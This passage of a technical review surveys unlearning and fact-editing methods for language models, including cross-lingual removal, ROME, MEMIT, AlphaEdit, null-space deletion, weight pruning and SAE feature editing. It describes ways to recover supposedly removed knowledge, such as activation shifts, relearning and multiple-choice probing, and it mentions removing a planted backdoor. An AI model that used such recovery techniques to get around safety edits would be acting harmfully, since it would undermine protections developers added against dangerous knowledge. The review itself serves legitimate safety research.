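Lizzo and Heck argue that a fixed benchmark supports only a claim about that benchmark. This seems right, even if the resources needed for broad testing might make a fixed benchmark a reasonable compromise. One working access path is enough to refute a claim that the information is inaccessible. They acknowledge that passing all three levels would still not prove deletion.

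Their evidence is more limited than the argument because it covers one removal method, five languages and invented facts that the models learned in a short fine-tuning stage. Real personal data from the original training might behave differently. The score is also indirect. A p-value of 0.0396 in Hindi shows that the model differs from one never trained on facts about the authors, but not that a Hindi speaker could get the answers. Showing such a leak requires checking what the model writes.

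### What the models write in other languages

In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues fine-tuned Aya-Expanse 8B, a successor to Aya 23, on TOFU in ten languages, then removed the facts about two authors in one language at a time. After removal in English, the model wrongly answered an English question about one author's awards, but it correctly named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French.

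Their main measure is the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length. The table shows some of their results after removal in English by gradient difference (gradient ascent with a term that protects the retain set) or NPO.

| Test language | Before removal | Gradient difference | NPO | Model that never saw the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
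| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Arabic | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

They conclude that forgetting mostly stays in the language of removal. That describes NPO well, but gradient difference removed about three quarters of the French probability. Removal spread somewhat further between languages with similar syntax, but the correlation was only 0.35 to 0.40, so syntactic similarity explains at most about a sixth of the variation.

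The results were different for stereotypes. When Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues trained the model in English to answer "Unknown" instead of choosing a nationality that fits a stereotype, it gave fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages. This may be because the training taught a general way of responding that the model could apply in any language, whereas each fact about an author has to be removed separately.

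Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, scored answers by meaning, so a correct answer counted as a leak even if it was reworded. They mostly used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, in five languages, to say "I don't know" about two authors. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen on TOFU in English, German and Russian, then removed the facts about the two authors in English only. The score fell from 95 to 4 in English and from 92 to 45 in German, but only from 94 to 84 in Russian. Removing the facts in all three languages together brought every score below 5. A developer who knows which languages matter can therefore stop the model from answering in each of them, though this takes more work and works only in those languages.

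In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen on TOFU's questions about fictional authors only in Turkish, after which it scored 99 in Turkish and 11 in English. Removing the facts about these authors in English still lowered the Turkish score by 55 points, even though the model could hardly answer the English questions before the removal.

Xiang and colleagues suspected that the model understands questions in a form common to several languages and has trouble only with putting the answer into words. They tested a version of Qwen fine-tuned only in English. It scored 11 on German questions, but the score rose by 61 points when they asked in German and told it to answer in English. So the language of the answer also affects how much knowledge a test can find, and a test entirely in German would have missed most of what this model knew.

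### Where the removal takes effect

Xiang and colleagues compared Qwen's activations layer by layer to see what the removal had changed. Before removal, a question and its translation produced similar activations until the last layers, where the model prepares its output. Removal changed this mostly in the late layers and hardly at all in the early and middle ones. The edited model therefore seemed to process the questions much as before but not to give the answer. Xiang and colleagues point out that similar activations don't prove that the model is retrieving the same fact. In a separate analysis, removal shifted the model's activations away from their earlier positions, but not back to those of the model that had never seen the authors.

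Xiang and colleagues tested this more directly by trying to reverse the suppression. They trained another copy of the model to forget different authors and measured how this shifted its activations on English questions. They then subtracted that shift from the first edited model's activations as it ran. This recovered about half of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, without further training or use of the removed answers. Subtracting the English shift also restored some answers in the other languages. Random shifts of the same size had a much smaller effect.

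These figures are close to a worst case, because Xiang and colleagues chose the strength of the shift by testing it on the removed facts. An attacker would also need access to the model's activations, which people who use a model through a website don't have. Even so, the result is hard to explain unless much of the information remained in the weights.

### Do differences in method explain the disagreement?

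The studies seem to disagree about whether removal spreads between languages. Lizzo and Heck report that it does with UNLEARN but not with older methods. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues find that it mostly does not, and Xiang and colleagues find that it depends on the languages. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers measured this spread.

The length-adjusted probability in *Multilingual Amnesia* is an average per token. For a 20-token answer, an average of 0.96 gives a 44% chance of producing the exact wording, while 0.68 gives about 0.04%. NPO's French score of 0.68 therefore understates the change in what the model is likely to write, although the model might still state the fact in other words. Xiang and colleagues' score would count that paraphrase as a leak. The p-value instead tests whether the pattern across all the questions resembles that of a model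 never trained on the authors.

The removal method also matters. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, forgetting spread much further across languages with gradient difference than with NPO, on the same model and questions. But NPO also removed less in English, so it may have been the weaker edit. The three methods in that study had similar patterns of transfer between languages, which suggests that the method mainly changes how strong the effect is.

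The studies also started from different models. Xiang and colleagues often fine-tuned in only one language, so scores in the others started at around 10 and could not fall much. *Multilingual Amnesia* started with high scores in all ten languages. Both studies removed knowledge of two authors, while Lizzo and Heck removed knowledge of twenty.

One conflict looks too large for these differences to explain easily. Lizzo and Heck report that unlearning English text with gradient difference cut Llama 3's Spanish utility from 0.59 to 0.05, while its English utility hardly changed. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, the same kind of training lowered French utility only from 0.51 to 0.48. Lizzo and Heck's larger forget set may account for some of the damage, but it's hard to see why unlearning English text would harm a model's Spanish so much more than its English.

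If further training mostly changes the late layers, where the model puts an answer into a particular language, its effects should spread unevenly across languages. UNLEARN might transfer better because it subtracts matrices from the attention weights in every layer, including the layers that handle what the languages share. But Xiang and colleagues did not test UNLEARN, and Lizzo and Heck did not try to reverse their edits by shifting activations. Without that test, UNLEARN's better transfer could mean that it removes the shared knowledge, or only that it suppresses the answers in more languages.

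## How can a fact be overwritten while other facts are protected?

Most methods for editing single facts are designed to correct them, for instance when a company appoints a new chief executive. They use a formula to compute new weights for an MLP layer, so that the model gives a new answer about one subject and keeps its old answers about everything else. The same methods can delete a fact if the new answer is empty.

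### An MLP matrix as a memory

These methods represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 XL recalls such facts. They found that the middle MLP layers mattered most, at the last token of the subject's name. Researchers dispute whether such tracing shows where to edit.

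They then treated the second weight matrix of such a layer as a memory. This matrix, $W$, takes in the activations of all the layer's neurons and returns the layer's output. The input vector is the key $k$ and the output vector is the value $v$, so $Wk=v$. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key represents the subject and the value carries what the model recalls about it. (In the sum given earlier for an MLP layer, each neuron had a key of its own. Here a single key holds the activations of all the neurons.)

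Suppose that training had stored a long list of pairs, with the keys as columns of $K$ and the values as columns of $V$, by making the squared error $\lVert WK-V\rVert^2$ as small as possible. Then

$$WKK^{\top}=VK^{\top}$$

This is an idealisation, because nobody trains a language model on such a list, but it lets us calculate how to change one pair with the least harm to the others.

### Deriving the edit

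Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (rank-one model editing), adds a change $D$ to $W$ so that the key $k_*$ returns a new value $v_*$. Because of the equation above, the error on the old pairs after the edit equals the old error plus $\lVert DK\rVert^2$. ROME therefore solves

$$\min_D \lVert DK\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Dk_*=r,\qquad r=v_*-Wk_*$$

where $r$ is the gap between the wanted output and the present one. With $C=KK^{\top}$, the solution is

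$$D=\frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

Multiplying $D$ by $k_*$ cancels the fraction and leaves $r$, as required. $D$ has rank one because all its outputs are multiples of $r$. $C$ measures how large the existing keys' components are in each direction, and its inverse shifts the edit towards directions where those components are small. Nobody can list a model's keys, so ROME estimates $C$ from Wikipedia text.

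ROME computes $k_*$ by averaging the activations over 50 short random openings, each followed by the subject's name. It finds $v_*$ by using gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model predict the new object but barely changes how the model continues "[subject] is a". It then calculates the new weights from the formula, with no further training.

As an example, take the toy layer from the first section, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), and suppose that it stores the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). We want (1, 0) to return a neutral value, say (1, 1), instead of (3, 1). Then $r=(-2,0)$ and

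$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+D=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The table compares this with a plain edit that ignores the other keys, which amounts to using the identity matrix for $C$.

| Key | Original output | Plain edit | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), to be overwritten | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1), to be kept | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
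| (1, 1), to be kept | (4, 3) | (2, 3) | (3, 3) |

ROME spreads the error over both keys to be kept, which halves the total squared error from 4 to 2. The total can't reach zero because those two keys span the whole plane.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a benchmark of false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they paraphrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, the model preferred that answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that figure to 40.4%.

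ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". This makes a corrected fact inconsistent across prompts, and it means a deleted fact can still be retrieved from the other direction.

### Editing thousands of facts

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts at once and called it MEMIT. Let $K_0$ hold the old keys, and let $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values. MEMIT minimises the squared error on the old and new pairs together. Setting the derivative to zero and subtracting the equation for the old pairs gives

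$$D=RK_1^{\top}\left(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1},\qquad R=V_1-WK_1$$

Here $C_0$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a number (typically 15,000) that sets how much the old facts count.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME as requiring the edited weights to store the new fact exactly, and MEMIT as balancing the new fact against preserving existing outputs. For a single fact with the same $C$, MEMIT's edit is ROME's edit multiplied by $q/(1+q)$, where $q=k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$. In the toy example $q$ is 2/3, so MEMIT moves the output only 40% of the way to the neutral value. This is partly because the old pair for (1, 0) is among those that $C$ protects. If we leave it out, the edit goes 67% of the way.

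MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights). It edits them in order, recomputing the activations after each one. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, GPT-J preferred the new object 98.9% of the time, and its accuracy on similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. When Meng and colleagues made the same edits one after another with ROME, both scores dropped to about 50%, the same as guessing.

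MEMIT does less well when it makes edits one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's accuracy on subjects similar to the edited ones fell steadily as these edits accumulated, although ROME lost almost three times as many of its own earlier edits as MEMIT did.

### From a new answer to no answer

To delete a fact with these formulas, one can choose the end-of-text token as the new object. Given the prompt "The mother tongue of David is", the model then stops writing instead of naming a language. Only $v_*$ changes in the formula. But the edit still adds a new behaviour, stopping at certain names, which may reveal which facts somebody wanted removed.

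Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, tried to avoid a replacement altogether. Their method, LAW, looks for the edit that most disturbs the outputs for the unwanted keys $K_w$, within a limit on how much it disturbs the model's keys in general:

$$\max_D \lVert DK_w\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\lVert DK\rVert^2}{\lVert K\rVert^2}\le\beta$$

LAW solves this by numerical optimisation. It starts from the MEMIT edit with the end-of-text token and sets $\beta$ to 1.1 times the disturbance that edit causes. The table gives results for GPT-J. The researchers counted only facts that the model knew before the edit. The reasoning score is the average of three tests and was 65.6 before the edit.

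| Source of the facts | Facts known before | Still known after MEMIT | Still known after LAW | Reasoning, MEMIT | Reasoning, LAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, a question-answering set | 1,951 | 5.5% | 0% | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| CounterFact | 5,702 | 20.6% | 3.1% | 65.0 | 63.9 |
| Wikipedia | 40,182 | 25.4% | 13.9% | 64.4 | 63.9 |

LAW removes more than MEMIT but weakens reasoning slightly. It works only on facts in subject-relation-object form, and its results depend heavily on its starting point. GPT-2 XL retained 88% of the zsRE facts when LAW started from random numbers, compared with 0.1% when it started from MEMIT's edit with the same $\beta$. Wang and colleagues suspect that the optimisation gets stuck. Another possible explanation lies in the objective, whose exact solution is a rank-one matrix that reads from a single direction, the one in which the unwanted keys are largest relative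 to keys in general. Such an edit would disturb some facts greatly and others very little, so LAW may work well because it stops close to MEMIT's edit.

### Protecting other facts with a null space

MEMIT and LAW both balance damage to other facts against success on the target. A stricter approach requires each edited layer's outputs on the retained examples to stay exactly the same. Let the columns of $H_R$ be the activations that enter a layer when the model processes those examples. As in the toy layer of the first section, the outputs are unchanged if the edit $D$ maps all of these activations to zero, so the condition is $DH_R=0$. If $H_R$ covers every token of a text and every edited layer meets the condition, the whole model processes that text as before.

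To find such edits, we need the directions that the retained activations don't use. $H_R$ may have a hundred thousand columns, so it is easier to work with $G=H_RH_R^{\top}$, a square matrix whose side is only the width of the layer. For any vector $x$,

$$x^{\top}Gx=\lVert H_R^{\top}x\rVert^2$$

$Gx=0$ exactly when $x$ is perpendicular to every retained activation. $G$ has perpendicular eigenvectors $u_i$, which are directions that it scales without rotating, by factors $\lambda_i$ called eigenvalues. Each $\lambda_i$ is the sum of the squared components of the retained activations along $u_i$. If $\lambda_i$ is zero, no retained activation has a component along $u_i$.

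With plenty of real text, hardly any eigenvalue is exactly zero. In practice, researchers choose a threshold $\gamma$ and build the projector from the directions below it:

$$N=\sum_{\lambda_i<\gamma}u_iu_i^{\top}$$

They then restrict the edit to the form $E=DN$. The retained outputs now change a little, but by no more than

$$\lVert EH_R\rVert\le\sqrt{\gamma}\,\lVert E\rVert$$

A lower threshold protects other facts better but leaves fewer directions for the edit. The effect of a threshold also depends on how $G$ is computed. If $G$ is a sum over examples, its eigenvalues grow as examples are added, so the same threshold becomes stricter.

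The bound depends on the size of the edit, and some deletions need a large edit. For an unwanted activation $h$, the edit changes the output by $Eh=ENh$, so only the part of $h$ in the permitted directions contributes to the change. Suppose the retained activations are (2, 0, 0.1), (2, 0, −0.1) and (0, 1, 0). The eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 0.02, so a threshold of 0.05 permits only the third axis. The table shows the edit needed to change the output for an unwanted activation by a vector of length 4.

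| Unwanted activation | Size of edit needed | Change to each of the first two retained outputs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2) | 2 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1, 0.1) | 40 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 0) | impossible | none |

In the second row, the edit harms two of the retained examples as much as it changes the target. In the third row, the constraint blocks the deletion completely. UNLEARN had a similar problem with removing arithmetic while protecting performance on GSM8K.

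### How well the protection holds in practice

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced this constraint into fact editing. They estimate the old keys $K_0$ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and build the projector $P$ from eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ below 0.01. The edit is

$$D=RK_1^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P+K_1K_1^{\top}P+I\right)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of facts edited earlier. This is close to MEMIT's formula, but the projector replaces the term for old facts. As in MEMIT, a gradient search supplies the new values, and the rest is a single calculation.

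AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT when Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B. The edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one 98.9% of the time with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. Its accuracy on similar subjects was 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. But that accuracy was 89.5% before any edits, so even with AlphaEdit the model lost more than 20 points on facts that the method was supposed to protect. This loss is consistent with the proof, which covers only the sampled keys, and the similar subjects may not be among them. Even for the sampled keys, the protection would be exact only if the discarded eigenvalues were zero.

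Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores, though not a secondary measure of how well the model's text fits the new fact. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance held up to 3,000 and deteriorated after about 5,000, as expected if each batch of edits uses up some of the available directions. Heavy editing also weakened the models' general abilities and changed when they refused requests. The method's advantage was uneven on newer model families, which Suresh and Hariharan attribute to assumptions about model structure that these families violate. The proof doesn't help if the method takes the subject's key from the wrong place.

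### Adapting the constraint to deletion

MEMIT and AlphaEdit have since become baselines for removing whole concepts, and three methods from 2026 adapt the null-space idea to deletion. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) appeared in May. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) appeared in October and proposes OBU, a method for subjects with both harmless and dangerous uses. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) appeared in November and proposes UUE, which adds small matrices to the model.

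| Method | Weights it edits | Constraint | How it computes the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAW | MLP output matrices | limited total change for ordinary keys | optimisation, starting from MEMIT |
| AlphaEdit | MLP output matrices | almost no change for sampled Wikipedia facts | search for new values, then a formula |
| ZeroUnlearn | MLP output matrices | no output along the deleted facts' old values | formula for a few facts, gradient descent for many |
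| OBU | attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers | no change along the main directions of harmless questions | gradient ascent, or a formula without training |
| UUE | new matrices placed after middle MLP layers | almost no change for the retain set | search for target values, then a formula |

For a small number of facts, ZeroUnlearn guarantees the deletion and protects other knowledge only through a penalty. It replaces the layer's weight matrix $W$ with one whose outputs, for any input, are at right angles to all the layer's original outputs for the unwanted facts. It also steers the unwanted keys towards an end-of-text output. The constraint applies to every subject, so if the outputs for Paris and Lyon share a component that represents France, deleting a fact about Paris removes that component for Lyon too. Each deleted fact can also remove one of the layer's output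 directions, so deleting 1,000 facts could remove about a third of the 3,072 directions in Llama 3.2 3B.

For larger sets, Lin and colleagues therefore switch to a version that protects sampled facts much as AlphaEdit does and only penalises overlap with the old outputs. They use gradient descent because an exact formula would take far too much computation. On 1,000 CounterFact facts in Llama 3.2 3B, this version lowered the average probability of the original answers from 22.1% to zero, and from 19.6% to 5.1% for paraphrases. After AlphaEdit, these probabilities were 1.4% and 10.2%. But the score for similar facts also fell from 20.6 to 12.4, compared with 15.7 after AlphaEdit. On zsRE, the deletion mostly failed, lowering the probability of the original answers only from 33.8% to 25.3%.

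UUE needs no replacement answer. For each unwanted example, it searches for an activation that would increase the model's confidence in the original answer, then uses the negative of that activation as the target. A formula gives the best edit within the permitted directions. The edit is stored in a separate matrix, and removing that matrix restores the original model. This is convenient for a developer, but anyone who receives the model in that form can also undo the edit. Multiplying the new matrix into the MLP's output matrix would at least hide the edit.

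On TOFU's 1% forget set, UUE lowered the overlap between LLaMA-2-7B's answers and the correct ones from 0.95 to 0.46, close to the 0.40 of a model never trained on that set. Overlap on the retain set fell from 0.98 to 0.91. Forget quality was 0.027, below TOFU's threshold of 0.05, and it was close to zero on the 5% set. Some of the edited Phi-1.5B model's answers were incoherent.

Further tests on Phi-1.5B support the theory. Without the projector, the model retained much less. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 hardly improved forgetting and slightly harmed retention. Shrinking the sample of general text in the retain set made little difference at first, but retention got worse once the sample became very small.

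### When harmful and harmless knowledge overlap

Ronchetti argues that a projector built from general text protects the wrong knowledge when the target is a dangerous skill. The knowledge most at risk is the harmless knowledge closest to that skill, such as how to check a security patch when the target skill is exploiting the flaw. OBU therefore takes its protected directions from 2,076 harmless questions, each with a dangerous counterpart. It keeps enough directions to account for 95% of the squared length of the harmless activations.

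The version without training computes

$$W'=W-WP_fP_\perp$$

where $P_f$ projects onto the main directions of the dangerous text and $P_\perp$ removes the protected ones. If all the dangerous directions are also protected, $P_fP_\perp$ is zero and nothing changes. Ronchetti found that there was usually room. With 100 harmless questions, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions in the layers that OBU edits. But room for an edit doesn't mean that the dangerous knowledge lies there.

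WMDP tests this with multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for attacks, and guessing scores 25%. The table gives accuracy on its cybersecurity questions and on MMLU, before and after each edit. The percentages for OBU show how much of the harmless activations it protects.

| Model | Method | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | UUE | 44.5 → 33.8 | 60.8 → 48.7 |
| Yi-34B | UUE | 49.7 → 27.4 | 72.6 → 71.0 |
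| Qwen3.5-4B | OBU, trained, 95% | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | OBU, trained, 95% | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | OBU, trained, 99% | 38.4 → 33.3 | 52.4 → 43.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | OBU, formula, 95% | 38.4 → 31.5 | 52.4 → 41.1 |

Only Yi-34B lost most of the dangerous knowledge while keeping its general knowledge. The null-space constraint may not be the reason, because RMU, which lacks it, did almost as well on that model (29.0 on dangerous knowledge and 70.6 on general knowledge). In Granite, both scores fell together, and protecting more directions raised both again.

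In Qwen, OBU changed the model's behaviour but left its knowledge almost untouched. The trained version cut the share of dangerous requests that the model answered from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered every harmless one. These figures count all answers, right or wrong. The effect seems to depend on whether the model already tended to refuse. SmolLM3-3B answered nearly all dangerous requests before the edit and still did so afterwards. Ronchetti concludes that OBU mainly steers models towards refusal and does not erase the underlying facts.

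## Can knowledge be cut out in finer pieces than neurons?

Deleting a neuron removes everything it does, and one neuron may contribute to several unrelated subjects. A finer method is to delete individual weights. Another is to rewrite the weights as combinations of new directions, chosen so that each corresponds to one concept or one kind of work, and then change only some of those directions.

### Deleting single weights

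*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compares five methods that delete neurons with six that delete single weights, as ways to stop models from reciting their training text. It counts a passage as memorised if the model, given the beginning, continues with exactly the original tokens.

Their best method, BalancedSubnet, learns a mask that marks each weight as kept or deleted. Training favours deleting weights that the model needs to recite the passages, and a penalty discourages deleting those it also needs for other text. The table shows some results for Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion weights.

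| Method | What it deletes | Passages recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | nothing | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Slimming | neurons | 58.0% | 20.1 |
| Activations | neurons | 7.1% | 25.5 |
| Greedy | weights | 1.4% | 34.6 |
| Subnet (no penalty) | weights | 3.2% | 29.4 |
| BalancedSubnet | weights | 6.5% | 22.7 |

Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that deleting weights removes memorised text better than deleting neurons. The smaller unit can't be the whole explanation, because four of the five weight methods they tried on this model raised perplexity more than any neuron method. The penalty seems to matter at least as much. In a small four-layer model with a planted backdoor, the backdoor still worked every time after each of the five neuron methods, and 97% of the time after Subnet. BalancedSubnet, which adds the penalty, removed the backdoor completely, although perplexity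 rose from 63 to 72.

Exact recitation is easy to break, since one wrong token is enough. These tests don't show whether the edited model could still paraphrase a passage.

### Splitting vectors into features

BalancedSubnet needs a list of passages to remove. To remove a whole subject, such as guns or Harry Potter, Gur-Arieh and colleagues look for directions that correspond to it. Their tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train separately on a model's activations. It describes an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

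$$m=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=\sum_f m_f w_f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each direction $w_f$ is called a feature, and $m_f$ is the amount of it in $h$. Training minimises

$$\lVert \hat h-h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_f |m_f|$$

The first term makes the sum match the original vector. The second makes most of the amounts zero, so each vector uses only a few features. The list has many more entries than the vector has numbers, which leaves room for unrelated concepts to have their own directions. Many features match a human concept, though the formula doesn't guarantee it.

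PISCES, a method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, applies an SAE to the weights themselves. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors $v_i$, so an SAE trained on such outputs should also be able to describe the individual vectors.

The first step is to find the features that belong to the concept. Multiplying $w_f$ by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores shows which tokens the feature promotes. For the culture of Greece, Gur-Arieh and colleagues started from "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens", added spelling variants and similar tokens, and searched for features that promote several of them. They then checked the candidates by hand, keeping a feature that promotes "Greek", "Greeks" and "griech" and rejecting one that promotes "Italians", "Americans" and "Greece" and seems to represent nationalities in general. They also dropped any feature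 whose removal clearly lowered the model's MMLU score.

Next, PISCES measures how much of each chosen feature every output vector contains. Let $m_{i,f}$ be the amount of feature $f$ in $v_i$, and let $\hat m_f$ be the largest amount in any of the output vectors. If

$$m_{i,f}\ge\tau\,\hat m_f$$

then PISCES replaces $m_{i,f}$ with $-\mu\,\hat m_f$ and rebuilds the vector from its features. The threshold $\tau$ sets how many vectors to edit, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the edit. (The method reverses the sign for a neuron whose activation is usually negative in texts about the concept.)

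Suppose three output vectors contain 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 of a feature for Greece. With $\tau=0.5$, the cut-off is 1.25, so the method edits the first two. The table uses $\mu=4$ and compares PISCES with setting the same amounts to zero.

| Output vector | Original amount | Set to zero | PISCES |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0 | −10 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 | −10 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer's output, if all three activations are 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −19.5 |

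Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried values of $\mu$ from 4 to 50. At these strengths, PISCES removes the concept from the chosen vectors and also makes them push the model away from it, strongly enough to outweigh the unedited vectors.

Rebuilding a vector from its features also introduces a small error, because the SAE's description is never exact. These errors add up over many vectors, so PISCES edits only the vectors above the threshold. Adding the change in the chosen features to the original vector, instead of rebuilding it, would avoid the error.

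### How well PISCES works

Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed eleven concepts, one at a time, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared PISCES with the fact editors MEMIT and AlphaEdit and with two training-based methods, RMU and ELM. (ELM trains the model to respond as if it knew little about the concept.) They tried 100 settings of each method for every concept. All scores in the table are percentages of the unedited model's score. The last column comes from a relearning test, with the answers filtered out of the training text.

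| Model | Method | Target concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
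| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

PISCES has the best score in every column, but some of its leads are negligible. In Llama, it beats RMU by less than one point on each of the first three measures, well within the margins of error. After relearning, its lead over RMU is much larger, at 28 points in both models. In Gemma, MEMIT resists relearning about as well as PISCES but halves the model's score for following ordinary instructions.

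Even with PISCES, relearning brought back more than half of the original accuracy, so much of the knowledge was still in the weights.

The results depend on whether the SAE has a suitable feature for the concept. PISCES worked best on concepts such as golf and baseball, for which the SAE had clear features. It did worse on uranium, where the features it found promoted words about nuclear topics in general. Removing a concept that needed many features also tended to remove more of the model's general knowledge.

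These tests asked the model to write its answers. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* also reports a multiple-choice test on eight of the concepts, with four options per question. After PISCES, Llama's accuracy on written answers fell from 74.5% to 5.3%, but its multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 86.2% to 51.5%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Gemma's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 6.5% on written answers and from 74.2% to 60.5% on multiple choice. The edited models could often recognise an answer that they could no longer produce. One would expect this because PISCES reverses the features that promote a concept's words, and the model doesn't have to write those words to choose an option.

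### Using features to guide training

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) selects SAE features to remove, then trains the model to stop using them. It chooses features by their activity, much as selective pruning chooses neurons. It first takes the features active on more tokens of the target text than of the retain text, ranked by the difference. It then keeps those whose total activation on the target text is high enough relative to that on the retain text.

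CRISP then trains a LoRA matrix on a loss with three parts:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{unlearn}}+\beta L_{\text{retain}}+\gamma L_{\text{coherence}}$$

The first part penalises activity of the chosen features on the target text. The second is the squared distance between the new and old activations on the retain text. The third does the same for a few harmless sentences close to the target, which helps the model keep writing sensibly about the subject. CRISP can therefore suppress a feature in texts about dangerous viruses and leave it active elsewhere, whereas PISCES changes a neuron's output vector for every text.

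On the biology questions of WMDP, CRISP lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 68.3% to 30.9%, close to guessing. Its accuracy on ordinary biology exams fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. RMU lowered accuracy to 34.5% on the WMDP questions and 67.8% on the exams. In Gemma 2 2B, RMU lowered WMDP accuracy slightly further than CRISP did (to 27.8% rather than 29.7%) but again harmed ordinary biology more. The gaps were smaller on the cybersecurity questions.

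CRISP also did less damage to the models' harmless writing. When Ashuach and colleagues prompted the edited models with "Viral replication requires host cells", Llama edited with RMU produced strings of "is" and "the", while Llama edited with CRISP explained how viruses use a cell to make proteins.

Choosing features by their activity can find relevant ones that a person reading their descriptions would probably reject. In Gemma, CRISP selected one feature that an online catalogue describes as being about flowers and another that it describes as being about financial crises. The first was also active on texts about viral replication, and the second on texts about poisoning and terrorism. But suppressing these features could also affect what the model knows about flowers or financial crises, which none of the tests measured separately.

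Ashuach and colleagues did not try to restore the removed knowledge by retraining the model. They warn that some of it may persist, and later tests show that it does.

### Editing the token embeddings

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* attributes part of this problem to the embedding table, which all these methods leave unchanged. The table holds one vector, called an embedding, for every token in the model's vocabulary. When "Hogwarts" appears in a text, the model starts from the embeddings of its tokens, which may already carry information about Harry Potter before any MLP layer processes them.

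The paper's method, EMBER, splits embeddings into features by matrix factorisation. It collects 300 sentences about the concept and 300 unrelated ones, and puts the embeddings of all their tokens into the columns of a matrix. It then approximates this matrix as a product:

$$E^{\top}\approx ZY$$

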